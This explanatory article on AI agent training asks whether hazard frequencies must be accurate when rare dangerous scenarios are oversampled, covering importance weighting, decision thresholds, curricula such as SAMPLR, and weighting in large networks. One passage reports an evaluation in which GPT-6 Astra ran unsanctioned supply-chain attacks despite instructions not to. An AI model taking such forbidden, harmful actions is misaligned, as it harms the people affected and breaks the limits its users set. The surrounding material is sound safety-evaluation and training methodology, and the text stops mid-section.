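# Do hazard frequencies need to be accurate when AI agents are trained on extra high-stakes scenarios?

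## What do hazard frequencies do in training an agent on extra high-stakes scenarios?

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a command line, a browser or a file system. It takes one action at a time, reading the result of each before picking the next, until it finishes or gives up. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt many practice tasks, score each attempt (called an episode), and adjust the model's parameters to make the choices that led to good scores more likely. Training produces a policy, which is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far.

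The policy an agent learns depends on the mix of tasks in its training. Most tasks are harmless whatever the agent does. A few contain a hazard, or high-stakes scenario, in which one of the available actions causes severe or irreversible harm, such as wiping a database that has no backup. Hazards are rare in real use, but developers often make them common in training on purpose, so they may not need to know the real rates. Whether they do depends on whether and where hazard frequencies enter the training computation.

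### Why developers oversample rare hazards

If a hazard occurs in 1 of 10,000 tasks and the developer trains on a representative sample in batches of 1,000 episodes, about nine batches in ten will contain no instance of the hazard, and the agent will learn nothing about it from them. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe this problem for self-driving cars, where safety-critical events may make up one part in a million of the data, and they note the same difficulty in medical diagnosis and aerospace. Ordinary data contain little information about such events, and the learning signal gets noisier as the events get rarer.

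The remedy is to oversample the hazard, which means setting its share of training episodes above its share of real tasks. An experiment in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested a finished agent that had to cross a small grid without running into moving lava. The agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, and plain simulation took 19,306 episodes on average before the estimate of that failure rate settled. When the simulator learned to steer the lava towards failures, and the calculation corrected for the steering, 552 episodes were enough. These figures are for testing, so they do not carry over directly to training, but in both cases fewer episodes are needed because more of them contain the event of interest.

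### An agent about to delete files

The example used throughout is an agent that a user has asked to free up disk space. In every episode, the agent reaches a point where it can either delete a set of files or ask the user first. Asking always averts harm but carries a penalty of 1 for interrupting the user. Deleting without asking carries no penalty if nobody needs the files and a penalty of 1,000 if somebody does. This penalty of 1,000 is the severity of the hazard, L. Somebody needs the files in 1 of every 10,000 real tasks, but the developer has raised this frequency to 20% in training episodes.

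What the developer wants is a policy with a low average loss in real use (a loss is a reward with the sign reversed). Over all types of scenario, that average is

J(π) = Σₛ p(s) · ℓ(π, s)

Here s runs over the types of scenario, p(s) is the share of real tasks that belong to type s, and ℓ(π, s) is the average loss of policy π on tasks of that type. Liu and Feng start from an expression of the same form and note that it covers reinforcement learning as well as learning from labelled examples. The file example has only two types of scenario, so the sum is short:

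J(π) = p · ℓ(π, hazard) + (1 − p) · ℓ(π, no hazard)

A policy that always deletes has an average loss of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 per task, compared with 1 for a policy that always asks.

### How a weight undoes the oversampling

Training episodes do not come from real use, though. They come from the developer's mix, in which the hazard has share q. A plain average over those episodes is the same sum with q in place of p. To recover the average that matters, the developer can multiply each episode's loss by an importance weight, w(s) = p(s)/q(s):

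Σₛ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · ℓ(π, s) = Σₛ p(s) · ℓ(π, s)

The q(s) terms cancel. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) derives the general version, which holds for any sampling distribution q(s) that is above zero wherever p(s) is. The condition is needed because weighting cannot make up for a type of scenario that training leaves out.

In the file example, an episode with the hazard gets the weight 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, and an episode without it gets 0.9999/0.8, or about 1.25. Out of a million training episodes, the 200,000 with the hazard then count as 100 and the other 800,000 count as 999,900, which matches the mix in a million real tasks. Chance affects the hazard's small contribution much less than it would in a faithful sample, because that contribution is based on 200,000 episodes instead of 100.

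The importance weight has to scale the whole episode, not only the penalty for a bad deletion. If a developer left the episodes unweighted and cut that penalty from 1,000 to 0.5, the average cost for an agent that deletes blindly would still be right, since 0.2 × 0.5 is again 0.1. But in an episode where a note in the folder makes it plain that somebody needs the files, deleting them would cost 0.5 and asking would cost 1, so training would favour deleting them. With the importance weight, deleting costs 0.5 and asking costs 0.0005, so asking remains the better choice.

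In longer tasks a hazard can appear at any step, so the correction applies at each step. Xu and colleagues weight each step by the true probability of what the environment did, divided by the probability with which the simulator made it happen. They assume that the true probability is known, which is reasonable when the researcher wrote the environment. That justification doesn't extend to how often real users keep files they need, because no researcher set that frequency.

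### The fact, the estimate and the choice

Three numbers are in play by now, and discussions of training data tend to run them together.

| Number | What it is | In the file example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency, p | A fact about real use | 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimate of p, written p̂ | The developer's belief about that fact | Whatever the developer's evidence suggests |
| Training share, q | A choice | 20% |

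The formula for the weight contains p, but developers don't know p exactly, so in practice they use an estimate, p̂, and the weight is p̂/q. The q's in the sum cancel as before, leaving the average loss in a world where the hazard has frequency p̂. An error in the estimate therefore changes the training objective. If p̂ is ten times too high, the agent is trained as if the hazard were ten times as common as it is.

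If the developer applies no weight, the computation does not use p̂. The sum is then the average loss in a world where the hazard's frequency equals its training share, q, even though the developer may have picked q only to give the agent enough practice.

In the file example, if the agent cannot tell whether anyone needs the files, training on the unweighted mix pushes it towards asking every time, because deleting has an average loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 and asking has a loss of 1. In real use, deleting has an average loss of 0.1, so asking every time has ten times the average loss of never asking. The implied frequency of 20% is 2,000 times the true one. The accuracy of the developer's estimate of p does not affect this result. Two developers, one who believes p is 1 in 10,000 and one who believes it is 1 in 100, will get the same agent (up to chance) if both train at 20% without weights.

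An estimate can still affect training through the choice of q. If a developer sets q at, say, a hundred times the believed frequency, q depends on p̂. The estimate has a more drastic effect if the developer drops a hazard from training because it seems too rare to bother with.

There is also a middle ground between full weighting and none. If hazard episodes have weight w₁ and all others have weight w₀, the implied frequency is

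q · w₁ / [q · w₁ + (1 − q) · w₀]

Practitioners do not always use the plain ratio as the weight. Kimura and Hino report that the plain weight is correct on average but numerically unstable in small samples, and they describe modified versions that accept some bias in return for stability. One of these raises the weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the weights in the file example become about 0.022 and 1.12, and the implied frequency is roughly 0.5%, even when the developer's estimate is perfectly accurate. That is far below 20% but still about fifty times the true frequency.

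In the file example there is little reason to accept that drawback, because the largest weight is 1.25. Instability comes mainly from large weights, which belong to scenarios that training under-represents. The danger is greater when weights multiply over many steps. A factor of 2 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 1,024. Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which they say is why most tests of this kind for self-driving cars handle only short stretches of driving.

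### Why estimates made before release are poor

A developer who does weight needs the estimate p̂ before the agent has any users. Errors in either direction can cause problems. Liu and Feng observe that when models predict other drivers' dangerous behaviour, overestimating its probability can make a car's decisions over-conservative, while underestimating it can lead to unexpected failures. At frequencies this low, a small absolute error can be a large relative one. A developer who puts p at 0.1% when it is 0.01% is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate is ten times too high.

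The natural way to estimate a hazard's frequency is to run the agent on realistic tasks and count how often the hazard occurs. The count will usually be zero, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the frequency. If a hazard has frequency p, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if n representative episodes contain no hazard, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 3/n. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that zero events do not show that a treatment is harmless.

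In the file example, a developer who sees no hazards in 3,000 episodes can conclude only that p is probably below 0.1%, which is ten times the true frequency of 1 in 10,000. A run of that length would contain no hazards about 74% of the time at the true frequency and 99.7% of the time at 1 in a million, so a clean run does little to distinguish the two, though they differ by a factor of 100. At the true frequency, the run would contain exactly one hazard about 22% of the time, and the obvious estimate would then be 1 in 3,000, more than three times too high. The developer would need about 100,000 representative episodes to expect ten hazards.

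Using the upper bound as the estimate can overstate a hazard's frequency, even when it is the only number available. Drug regulation has a similar problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning a frequency to harms that appear only after a drug reaches the market, and this can give an unobserved harm a higher frequency than it really has. The same article notes that the rule applies to subgroups. Smaller samples give higher bounds, so if only 100 of the 3,000 clean episodes took place on shared company servers, the bound for those servers is 3%.

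All of this assumes that the episodes are representative, which they rarely can be before release. Developers write test tasks or generate them with other models, and there is no reason to expect either method to reproduce the rate at which real people leave valuable files in folders that look disposable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also asks how thorough the detection methods were. This matters for deleted files because the owner may not notice they are gone for months, and an automatic grader that checks only for free disk space will score the episode as a success.

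A developer can also try to estimate the ratio p/q directly, by comparing a sample of real tasks with a sample of training tasks. Kimura and Hino survey several such methods and report that their accuracy deteriorates significantly when the two distributions are far apart. Heavy oversampling deliberately moves them apart. The methods also need a sample of real tasks, which the developer lacks before release.

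### The agent's behaviour changes the frequency

Even a perfect measurement of p can go out of date, because p depends on the agent's behavior as well as the environment. In Xu and colleagues' formulas, the probability that an agent passes from one situation to another combines the probability that the agent takes each action with the probability of how the environment responds. They could hold the action probabilities fixed because they were testing a finished policy, but training changes the policy.

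Further training can change p even when the users and their requests stay the same, because it can change which files the agent proposes to delete. An agent that clears only its own temporary folder will seldom come across files that somebody needs. Suppose training makes it more capable, and it starts to clear shared project folders as well because this frees more space. If needed files are ten times as common among the files it now proposes to delete, p rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Training can also lower p, for instance if the agent learns to keep its temporary files apart from everything else. A value of p measured before training may therefore be wrong for the trained agent.

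Recent test results give an idea of how inaccurate such figures can become when applied to a different model or task. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took severe harmful actions that nobody had requested far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the more exact figures, 29.2% of simulated runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The researchers built every scenario to tempt the model, so these percentages are failure rates and don't measure hazard frequencies, meaning how often users would put the model in such a position. Still, using Sol's failure rate to predict Astra's would have given an estimate more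 than four times too low. The wording of the task mattered even more. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most, adding one sentence about what was out of scope cut the count from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The choice of tests may matter as well, since OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

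## When does a wrong frequency change what the agent should do?

Even if developers' estimates of p are often wrong by a factor of four or ten, errors of that size sometimes don't change the agent's best action. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, worked out when such errors do change it. They studied agents trained on a curriculum, a mix of scenarios that an algorithm keeps adjusting towards those the agent can learn most from. A curriculum shifts the frequencies of scenarios much as a developer does by oversampling hazards by hand, so the result applies to both.

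### Visible and hidden hazards

Suppose the agent is partway through an episode. Its history, h, is everything it has observed and done so far. The best way to carry on is the one with the lowest average loss over the scenarios the agent might be in:

ℓ(π | h) = Σₛ P(s | h) · ℓ(π | h, s)

Here P(s | h) is the probability that the scenario is s, given the history. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to the frequency of the scenario times the probability of that history arising in it:

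P(s | h) ∝ p(s) · P(h | s)

The missing constant, 1/P(h), is the same for every way of carrying on, so it cannot affect which one is best. The agent should therefore minimize

Σₛ p(s) · P(h | s) · ℓ(π | h, s)

This is Jiang and colleagues' central equation, written with losses instead of rewards. Only the first of the three factors depends on how common the scenarios are. If a developer trains on a different mix of scenarios and applies no weights, q(s) replaces p(s) and the rest of the sum stays the same.

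Now suppose the history is compatible with only one scenario, s*. Then P(h | s) is zero for all the others, their terms vanish, and what remains is

p(s*) · P(h | s*) · ℓ(π | h, s*)

Replacing p(s*) with q(s*) multiplies the loss of every policy by the same positive number. The ranking of the policies doesn't change, and neither does the best one. (The paper sets P(h | s*) to 1 at this step. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis, corrects this: any probability above zero will do, since it too multiplies every policy's loss alike.)

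The argument holds only if q(s*) is above zero. If training leaves the scenario out, the sum is zero for every policy, and training does not favour one action over another. So a shift in frequencies is harmless when the history reveals the scenario and every scenario that occurs in use also occurs in training.

If the history leaves two or more scenarios open, more than one term remains, and changing the mix changes their relative weights. This may change which policy is best. The best policy may also stay the same, either because one action is best in all the remaining scenarios or because the shift is too small to matter.

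A hazard is visible if the agent can tell from its observations, before it must act, whether the hazard is present, and hidden if it can't. In the file example, a note in the folder reading "do not delete, only copy" makes the hazard visible. Whether such notes appear in one task in ten or one in a million, the agent should ask before deleting anything. Files that the agent created a minute earlier as scratch space are visibly safe, and it should delete them. In both cases, the hazard's frequency doesn't affect what the agent should do.

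### The threshold for asking

With a hidden hazard and no clues, the agent has to weigh the two possibilities by how common they are. The penalties in the file example are:

| | Somebody needs the files | Nobody needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 1 | 1 |
| Delete | 1,000 | 0 |

Deleting has an average loss of p × 1,000 and asking has a loss of 1, so the agent should ask when p is above 1/1,000. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold for any choice between two actions with two possible states of the world. For this table, the threshold is the extra loss from asking when nobody needs the files, divided by the sum of that and the extra loss from deleting when somebody does. This gives 1/(1 + 999), which is also 1/1,000.

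When the threshold is low, the right action is often the one that suits the less likely state of the world. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Likewise, an agent that is 99.8% sure the files are junk should still ask, because the 0.2% chance that they aren't is twice the threshold.

For an agent without clues, an estimate only needs to be on the correct side of the threshold. The table shows what happens when the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 but the developer trains the agent as if it were higher or lower.

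| Frequency used in training | Average loss from deleting at that frequency | Resulting action | Average loss in real use | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Delete | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | Delete | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 in 500 | 2 | Ask | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 200 | Ask | 1 | 0.9 |

An estimate five times too high causes no loss, and one twenty times too high causes a loss of 0.9 per task. Higher estimates don't increase the loss further, so the unweighted 20% mix causes no more loss than the estimate of 1 in 500.

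### Overestimates and underestimates

The avoidable loss in the last column is called regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one available in the same situation. For the agent without clues, regret is zero if the true and estimated frequencies are on the same side of the threshold. If they are on opposite sides, regret depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low.

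If an overestimate makes the agent ask when it should delete, the regret is 1 − pL, which can never exceed 1, the loss from asking. If an underestimate makes it delete when it should ask, the regret is pL − 1, which can be large. For example, when the true frequency is 0.005 and the estimate is 0.0005, ten times too low, deleting has an average loss of 5 and the regret is 4 per task. When the true frequency is 0.0005 and the estimate is 0.005, ten times too high, the regret is 0.5.

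This is a reason to round estimates up, though a weaker one than it may seem. An overestimate can do less harm on any one task than an underestimate, but that harm recurs on every task and adds up. At the true frequency, an agent that asks every time interrupts users 10,000 times for each bad deletion it prevents, while the developer considers a bad deletion only as harmful as 1,000 interruptions.

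Whether to round up depends on how likely the developer thinks the high frequencies are. The average loss from deleting is proportional to the hazard frequency p, so a developer with several candidate values should compare their probability-weighted mean with the threshold. Suppose the developer gives a 90% chance to a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance to 1 in 100. The most likely value is far below the threshold, but the mean is 0.00109, just above it, so asking is the better policy given what the developer knows.

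The accuracy of the assumed frequency can become mostly irrelevant if the agent can easily check for the hazard. Jiang and colleagues point out that uncertainty may persist because removing it takes effort, and a developer can often change how much effort it takes. Suppose the agent can consult an access log that always settles whether anybody needs the files. Each check adds a loss of 0.05, and the agent asks if somebody does need them. Checking every time then has an average loss of 0.05 + p, or about 0.05 in real use, which is half the loss from deleting blindly. It is also the best policy for any assumed frequency between about 1 in 20,000 and 95%. A developer who trains at an unweighted 20% gets the same agent as one who knows p exactly, because the check shows the agent whether the hazard is present.

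### Partial evidence

Real clues are seldom as good as that log. A folder may have a suggestive name, or contain a file that somebody edited last week. Such clues shift the probability of the hazard without settling it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(h | hazard) / P(h | no hazard)

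The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely the evidence is when somebody needs the files as when nobody does. The threshold for asking is 1/1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and the true frequency is 1/10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. A warning sign therefore justifies asking only if it is at least about ten times as likely when somebody needs the files (9,999/999 ≈ 10).

Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all needed sets of files contain something edited in the past week, compared with 4% of unneeded sets. A recent edit then has a likelihood ratio of 12.5, which raises the odds of the hazard to 1:800, and the agent should ask. If instead 10% of unneeded sets contained a recent edit, the ratio would be only 5, the odds would be 1:2,000, and the agent should delete.

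Developers don't have to program this arithmetic into the agent, because the policy with the lowest average training loss follows it, taking its starting odds from the training mix. A large network may or may not learn that policy. If it does, an agent trained at an uncorrected 20% starts from odds of 1 to 4 and needs evidence of about 250 to 1 in favour of safety to reach 1 to 999. The absence of recent edits occurs in 96% of unneeded sets and 50% of needed ones, so it provides only about 2 to 1 in favour of safety, and the agent asks.

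| Frequency used in training | The agent should ask if the evidence for the hazard is stronger than |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 to 2 |
| 20% | 1 to 250 |

A wrong frequency changes the agent's action only when the likelihood ratio of the evidence falls between the correct threshold and the wrong one. For the uncorrected 20% mix, that range is between 1:250 and 10:1. When the agent can see whether a hazard is present, the ratio is zero or infinite, so it falls outside the range however wide the range is. An agent with no clues has a ratio of 1, which is inside the range, so the wrong frequency changes what it does.

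Partial evidence also means that an estimate on the right side of the threshold can still lead to wrong decisions. Using 1 in 2,000 did no harm to the agent without clues, but it lowers the ratio a clue needs to make the agent ask from 10 to 2. When a clue has a ratio of 5, for example, the agent now asks although it should delete. The regret is modest, at most 0.8 in any such case, and the total depends on how many tasks come with clues whose ratios fall between 2 and 10.

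### Correcting the frequency afterwards

With the odds form, a developer can also correct a probability learned from the wrong mix by dividing out the old odds and multiplying in the new ones. Elkan proves a theorem that amounts to this. Suppose a developer trains a separate classifier on the 20% mix to estimate the probability that somebody needs the files. Going from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 1 to 9,999 means dividing the classifier's odds by about 2,500. An output of 50% becomes about 1 in 2,500, and the agent should delete. An output of 80% becomes about 1 in 625, and it should ask. The 0.1% threshold for asking applies to the corrected probability and corresponds to an uncorrected output of about 71%.

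The theorem assumes that only the frequency changes, so that needed files look the same in training as in use, and so do unneeded ones. That is doubtful when developers write the hazards themselves. If their planted files carry more obvious warnings than real ones, the likelihood ratios are wrong too, and correcting the frequency won't fix them. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) describes another problem, with a similar formula used when developers discard part of the common class. That formula is exact for a perfect classifier but doesn't account for a real classifier's errors, so it may work poorly in practice.

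Still, correcting afterwards is attractive when estimates made before release are poor. Elkan suggests training on equal shares of both classes when the frequency is unknown, then applying the frequency once it is available. A developer could start with a cautious guess at the frequency, count hazards after release and update that one number without retraining.

Another of Elkan's theorems explains why oversampling without weights is sometimes right. Standard classifiers treat both kinds of error as equally bad, so they act when the probability of a hazard reaches 50%. To make such a classifier act at 1/1,000 instead, the developer can cut the number of safe examples to 1/999 of the original, which raises the hazard frequency in the training data from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. The oversampling then accounts for the severity of the hazard. In the file example, the loss already includes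 the penalty of 1,000, so a developer who also oversamples without weights counts the severity twice.

Elkan nevertheless advised against building costs into the training mix. He recommended learning from the data as they are, then applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. He based this on Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on them. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent support from neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. It compares networks trained with that weighting to networks trained without it, whose predictions were adjusted afterwards. Judged by the weighted loss itself, the adjusted networks did better in every run and at every stage of training. A second test, on a standard set of everyday images,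 also favoured adjusting afterwards.

Their explanation is that a network has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose what to do about them, and heavy weighting weakens the incentive to learn. When errors on one side are penalized so heavily that the network inflates all its predictions in that direction, learning finer distinctions improves its results less. In the file example, the incentive can disappear entirely. At the true frequency, an agent that asks only when it sees a recent edit has an average loss of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for one that always deletes, so learning to notice edits reduces the loss slightly. At an uncorrected 20%, asking is best with or without a recent edit, so learning to notice edits doesn't reduce the loss.

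It is less clear how far this helps with agents. A developer can adjust the probability that a classifier outputs, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning outputs an action, which already depends on the hazard frequency in training. To correct for that frequency afterwards, the developer would need the separate classifier described above and a rule that makes the agent ask when the corrected probability is over the threshold.

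### Frequency times severity

Everything so far took the severity, L, as given. In practice somebody has to decide how many interruptions a lost folder is worth, and that number is often rougher than the frequency. The two enter the decision together. An agent without clues should ask when p × L is greater than the price of asking, and with partial evidence the rule for rare, severe hazards is very nearly

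likelihood ratio × p × L > price of asking

Doubling p has the same effect on the decision as doubling L. Elkan makes the related general point that a table of losses for two actions and two states has four entries, but only one degree of freedom, the threshold, matters for choosing an action. With the loss from asking fixed at 1, L sets that threshold, so an error in L shifts the decision just as an error in p does.

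Measuring p precisely helps little if L is known only to an order of magnitude. Suppose the developer thinks a bad deletion is as bad as 300 to 3,000 interruptions. If p is 1 in 10,000, the product of p and L is between 0.03 and 0.3, and the agent should go ahead with the deletion wherever L falls in that range. If p is 1 in 2,000, the product is between 0.15 and 1.5, so the right action depends on L, and measuring p to three digits will not settle it.

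By the same reasoning, the developer can probably stop refining p once its error is clearly smaller than the error in L. Suppose the two errors are independent and L is typically off by a factor of 10. If p is typically off by a factor of 100, their product is typically off by a factor of about 170. Reducing the error in p to a factor of 3 brings that down to about 13, while knowing p perfectly would bring it down only to 10.

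Severity can also vary from case to case, and the agent may be able to see some of that variation. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above roughly 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above roughly 4%. An agent that can tell a folder of screenshots from a folder of accounts should likewise use a different threshold for each, because no single value of L would be right for both.

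The product rule only covers decisions under uncertainty. Once the hazard is visible, p no longer matters, and L only has to be greater than what the agent loses by asking. The earlier example, where the penalty was cut to 0.5, did not meet that condition.

### The fruit task

Jiang and colleagues tested their condition in two simulated environments. In one, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and eat either an apple or a banana in the last room. Only one fruit was right in each level, and the agent had no information about which. The apple was right in 70% of levels, for a reward of 3, and the banana was right in the other 30%, for a reward of 10. Always choosing the apple earned an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, while always choosing the banana earned 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

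The banana stays the better choice until the apple is right in more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77%. A training mix that made the apple right in 50% of levels would be off by 20 percentage points, but the banana would still be the better choice. If the mix made the apple right in 80% of levels, the apple would become the better choice.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing training levels. The simplest, domain randomization, drew every level at its true frequency. Prioritized level replay (PLR), an existing curriculum method, stored levels where it estimated that the agent's regret was high and trained the agent on those. The third, a variant of PLR, could choose the number of rooms but had to draw the right fruit at the true 70%.

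The unrestricted curriculum did worst. Whichever fruit the agent came to prefer, levels in which the other fruit was right had higher regret. The share of apple levels therefore swung back and forth during training, and the best choice changed with it. When the fruit frequency was fixed at its true value, the agent settled on the banana and also learned to handle more rooms. Both variants adapted the rooms, so the difference in results comes from the fruit frequencies.

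In further runs where the apple was the right choice in 50% and 30% of levels, the curriculum did less harm the further the true frequency was from 77%, as expected from the threshold. However, the errors in this experiment kept changing, so the agent had to keep adapting to them. A developer who uses one wrong frequency throughout training would give the agent a stable target, so the experiment is better evidence for the threshold than for how much harm a fixed error does.

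Accurate frequencies do not help an agent that hasn't learned the rest of the task. Domain randomization used the correct frequencies throughout, but its average return was only about 1.0 because the agent rarely got through the rooms.

### Driving on black ice

The other environment was a racing game with patches of black ice that the agent could not see. The car could not accelerate or brake on the ice. Each track had its own ice rate, drawn from a distribution in which most tracks had little ice and the average was 1 tile in 16. The score rose with the distance the car covered and its speed.

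Here it is not enough to fix the hidden fact at its true frequency, as in the fruit task. A driver needs practice on ice to learn how to handle it, and at true frequencies there is little ice to practise on. The researchers wanted the curriculum to be free to choose icy tracks without teaching the agent that ice is common. Their method, SAMPLR (for sample-matched PLR), does this with what they call fictitious transitions. At each step of training:

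1. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car from the first.
2. The method works out how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given the true distribution of ice rates and the tiles the car has already crossed.
3. It redraws the ice on all the unvisited tiles with that probability.
4. The agent acts, and learns from the score and the next state that the second simulator produces.

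The car therefore gets into the unusual situations the curriculum selected, but the agent learns what to do in them as if the road ahead had a realistic amount of ice. The second step uses Bayes' rule again. After n tiles, of which k had ice, the expected ice rate on the rest of the track is (1 + k)/(16 + n). After 20 tiles, this rate is about 3% if none had ice and about 17% if five did.

The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them on models of Formula 1 tracks, at the true distribution of ice and at much higher rates. The average scores were:

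| Ice in the test | Domain randomization | PLR, uncorrected | PLR with ice drawn at true frequencies | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, the difference between SAMPLR and the curriculum with ice at true frequencies is too small to be meaningful, given a standard error of 6 for each. The extra practice on ice did not make the SAMPLR agent too cautious on ordinary roads. At 40% ice, it scored more than twice as much as any of the others, a gap well outside the standard errors. The SAMPLR agent therefore handled the hazard better without doing measurably worse in normal use, which is what a developer who oversamples hopes for.

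The uncorrected curriculum came last in every row because uncorrected PLR exposed the agent to less ice than domain randomization did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ice-free tracks allow higher scores, so there is more to lose on them, and a method that looks for high regret drifts towards them. The experiment therefore shows that a distorted mix can hurt, but not that oversampling a hazard makes an agent over-cautious, like the driver in the paper's introduction who has trained on too much ice and crawls along in fair weather. It also shows that a method meant to find difficult cases can reduce the share of a hazard, so a developer who uses one should measure q and not assume that it is high.

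SAMPLR needs a simulator that the developer can reset to any state, and it needs the true distribution of the hidden hazard. The researchers had both because they wrote the game and chose the ice rates. They note that a developer who doesn't know the distribution could estimate it from samples of the real environment, but they did not test the method with a wrong estimate. In principle, an agent trained with a wrong estimate would learn the best policy for the estimated frequency, as it would with importance weights computed from the same estimate.

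In the file example, the developer could use the method to fill training with folders that somebody needs and, when the agent decides, redraw whether anybody needs them. An agent with no clues would then receive the penalty of 1,000 only once in 10,000 deletions, which brings back the sparse signal that the developer oversampled to avoid. Penalizing each blind deletion by the average loss of 0.1 would remove that noise, but the developer needs a value for p to compute that average.

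## Do the weights still matter once a large neural network is trained?

An error in the estimate of p changes the training objective, but the trained network may still behave the same. In some experiments, networks trained with weights that differed by a factor of thousands behaved nearly the same. Whether this happens with an agent depends on how much its network can represent, how long training lasts and whether the hazard is visible.

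### Models that can be right everywhere

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gives the classical result. Under covariate shift, some inputs are more or less common in use than in training, but the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. With enough data, importance weights then change what a model learns only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the right probabilities for every input.

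Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides, derives this in a few lines. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. At any input x, the average loss with parameters θ exceeds the average loss with the true parameters θ* by

KL( p(· | x, θ*) ‖ p(· | x, θ) ) ≥ 0

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. So no other parameters do better than θ* at any input, and θ* also minimizes the weighted average over inputs, whatever the weights are.

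A misspecified model can't fit all the data, and the weights on the training examples determine where it makes errors. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve. Raising the weight of some points pulls the line towards them and away from the rest.

Oversampling a visible hazard is a covariate shift. Folders with a "do not delete" note become more common in training, but the right action for such a folder stays the same. Oversampling a hidden hazard raises the share of identical-looking folders that somebody needs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. This changes the probability of the answer given the input, a case that Shimodaira's result doesn't cover.

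### Why the weights can fade

Large networks can often fit every example in a finite training set, which is another reason the weights may not affect what they learn. For example, a classifier might give each folder a score, positive for "ask" and negative for "delete", with the boundary at zero. The training data are separable if some setting of the parameters puts every example on the correct side of the boundary.

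For an example that is well on the correct side by a margin m, the usual loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores. As the margins grow without limit, a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less. The examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss, and the boundary moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. That position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

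Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. After t steps of training, the gap between the direction of the boundary and its final direction is at most a constant times

(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

Here n is the number of examples, γ is the largest achievable margin, and M limits how extreme the weights can be. D measures how far the weights are from an ideal set that favours examples near the boundary. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change how fast the boundary approaches its final position but not the position itself. The approach can be very slow because the denominator grows with log t. The bound reached after 1,000 steps is halved only after a million steps in total.

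Xu, Ye and Ruan also proved that some nonlinear networks reach the largest possible margin regardless of the weights. They assumed that the network separates its training data and that any penalty on large parameters is close to zero.

### Cats, dogs and sentence pairs

Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary networks behave this way. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They tried 17 ratios of the two class weights, from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained from nine random starting points at each ratio. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

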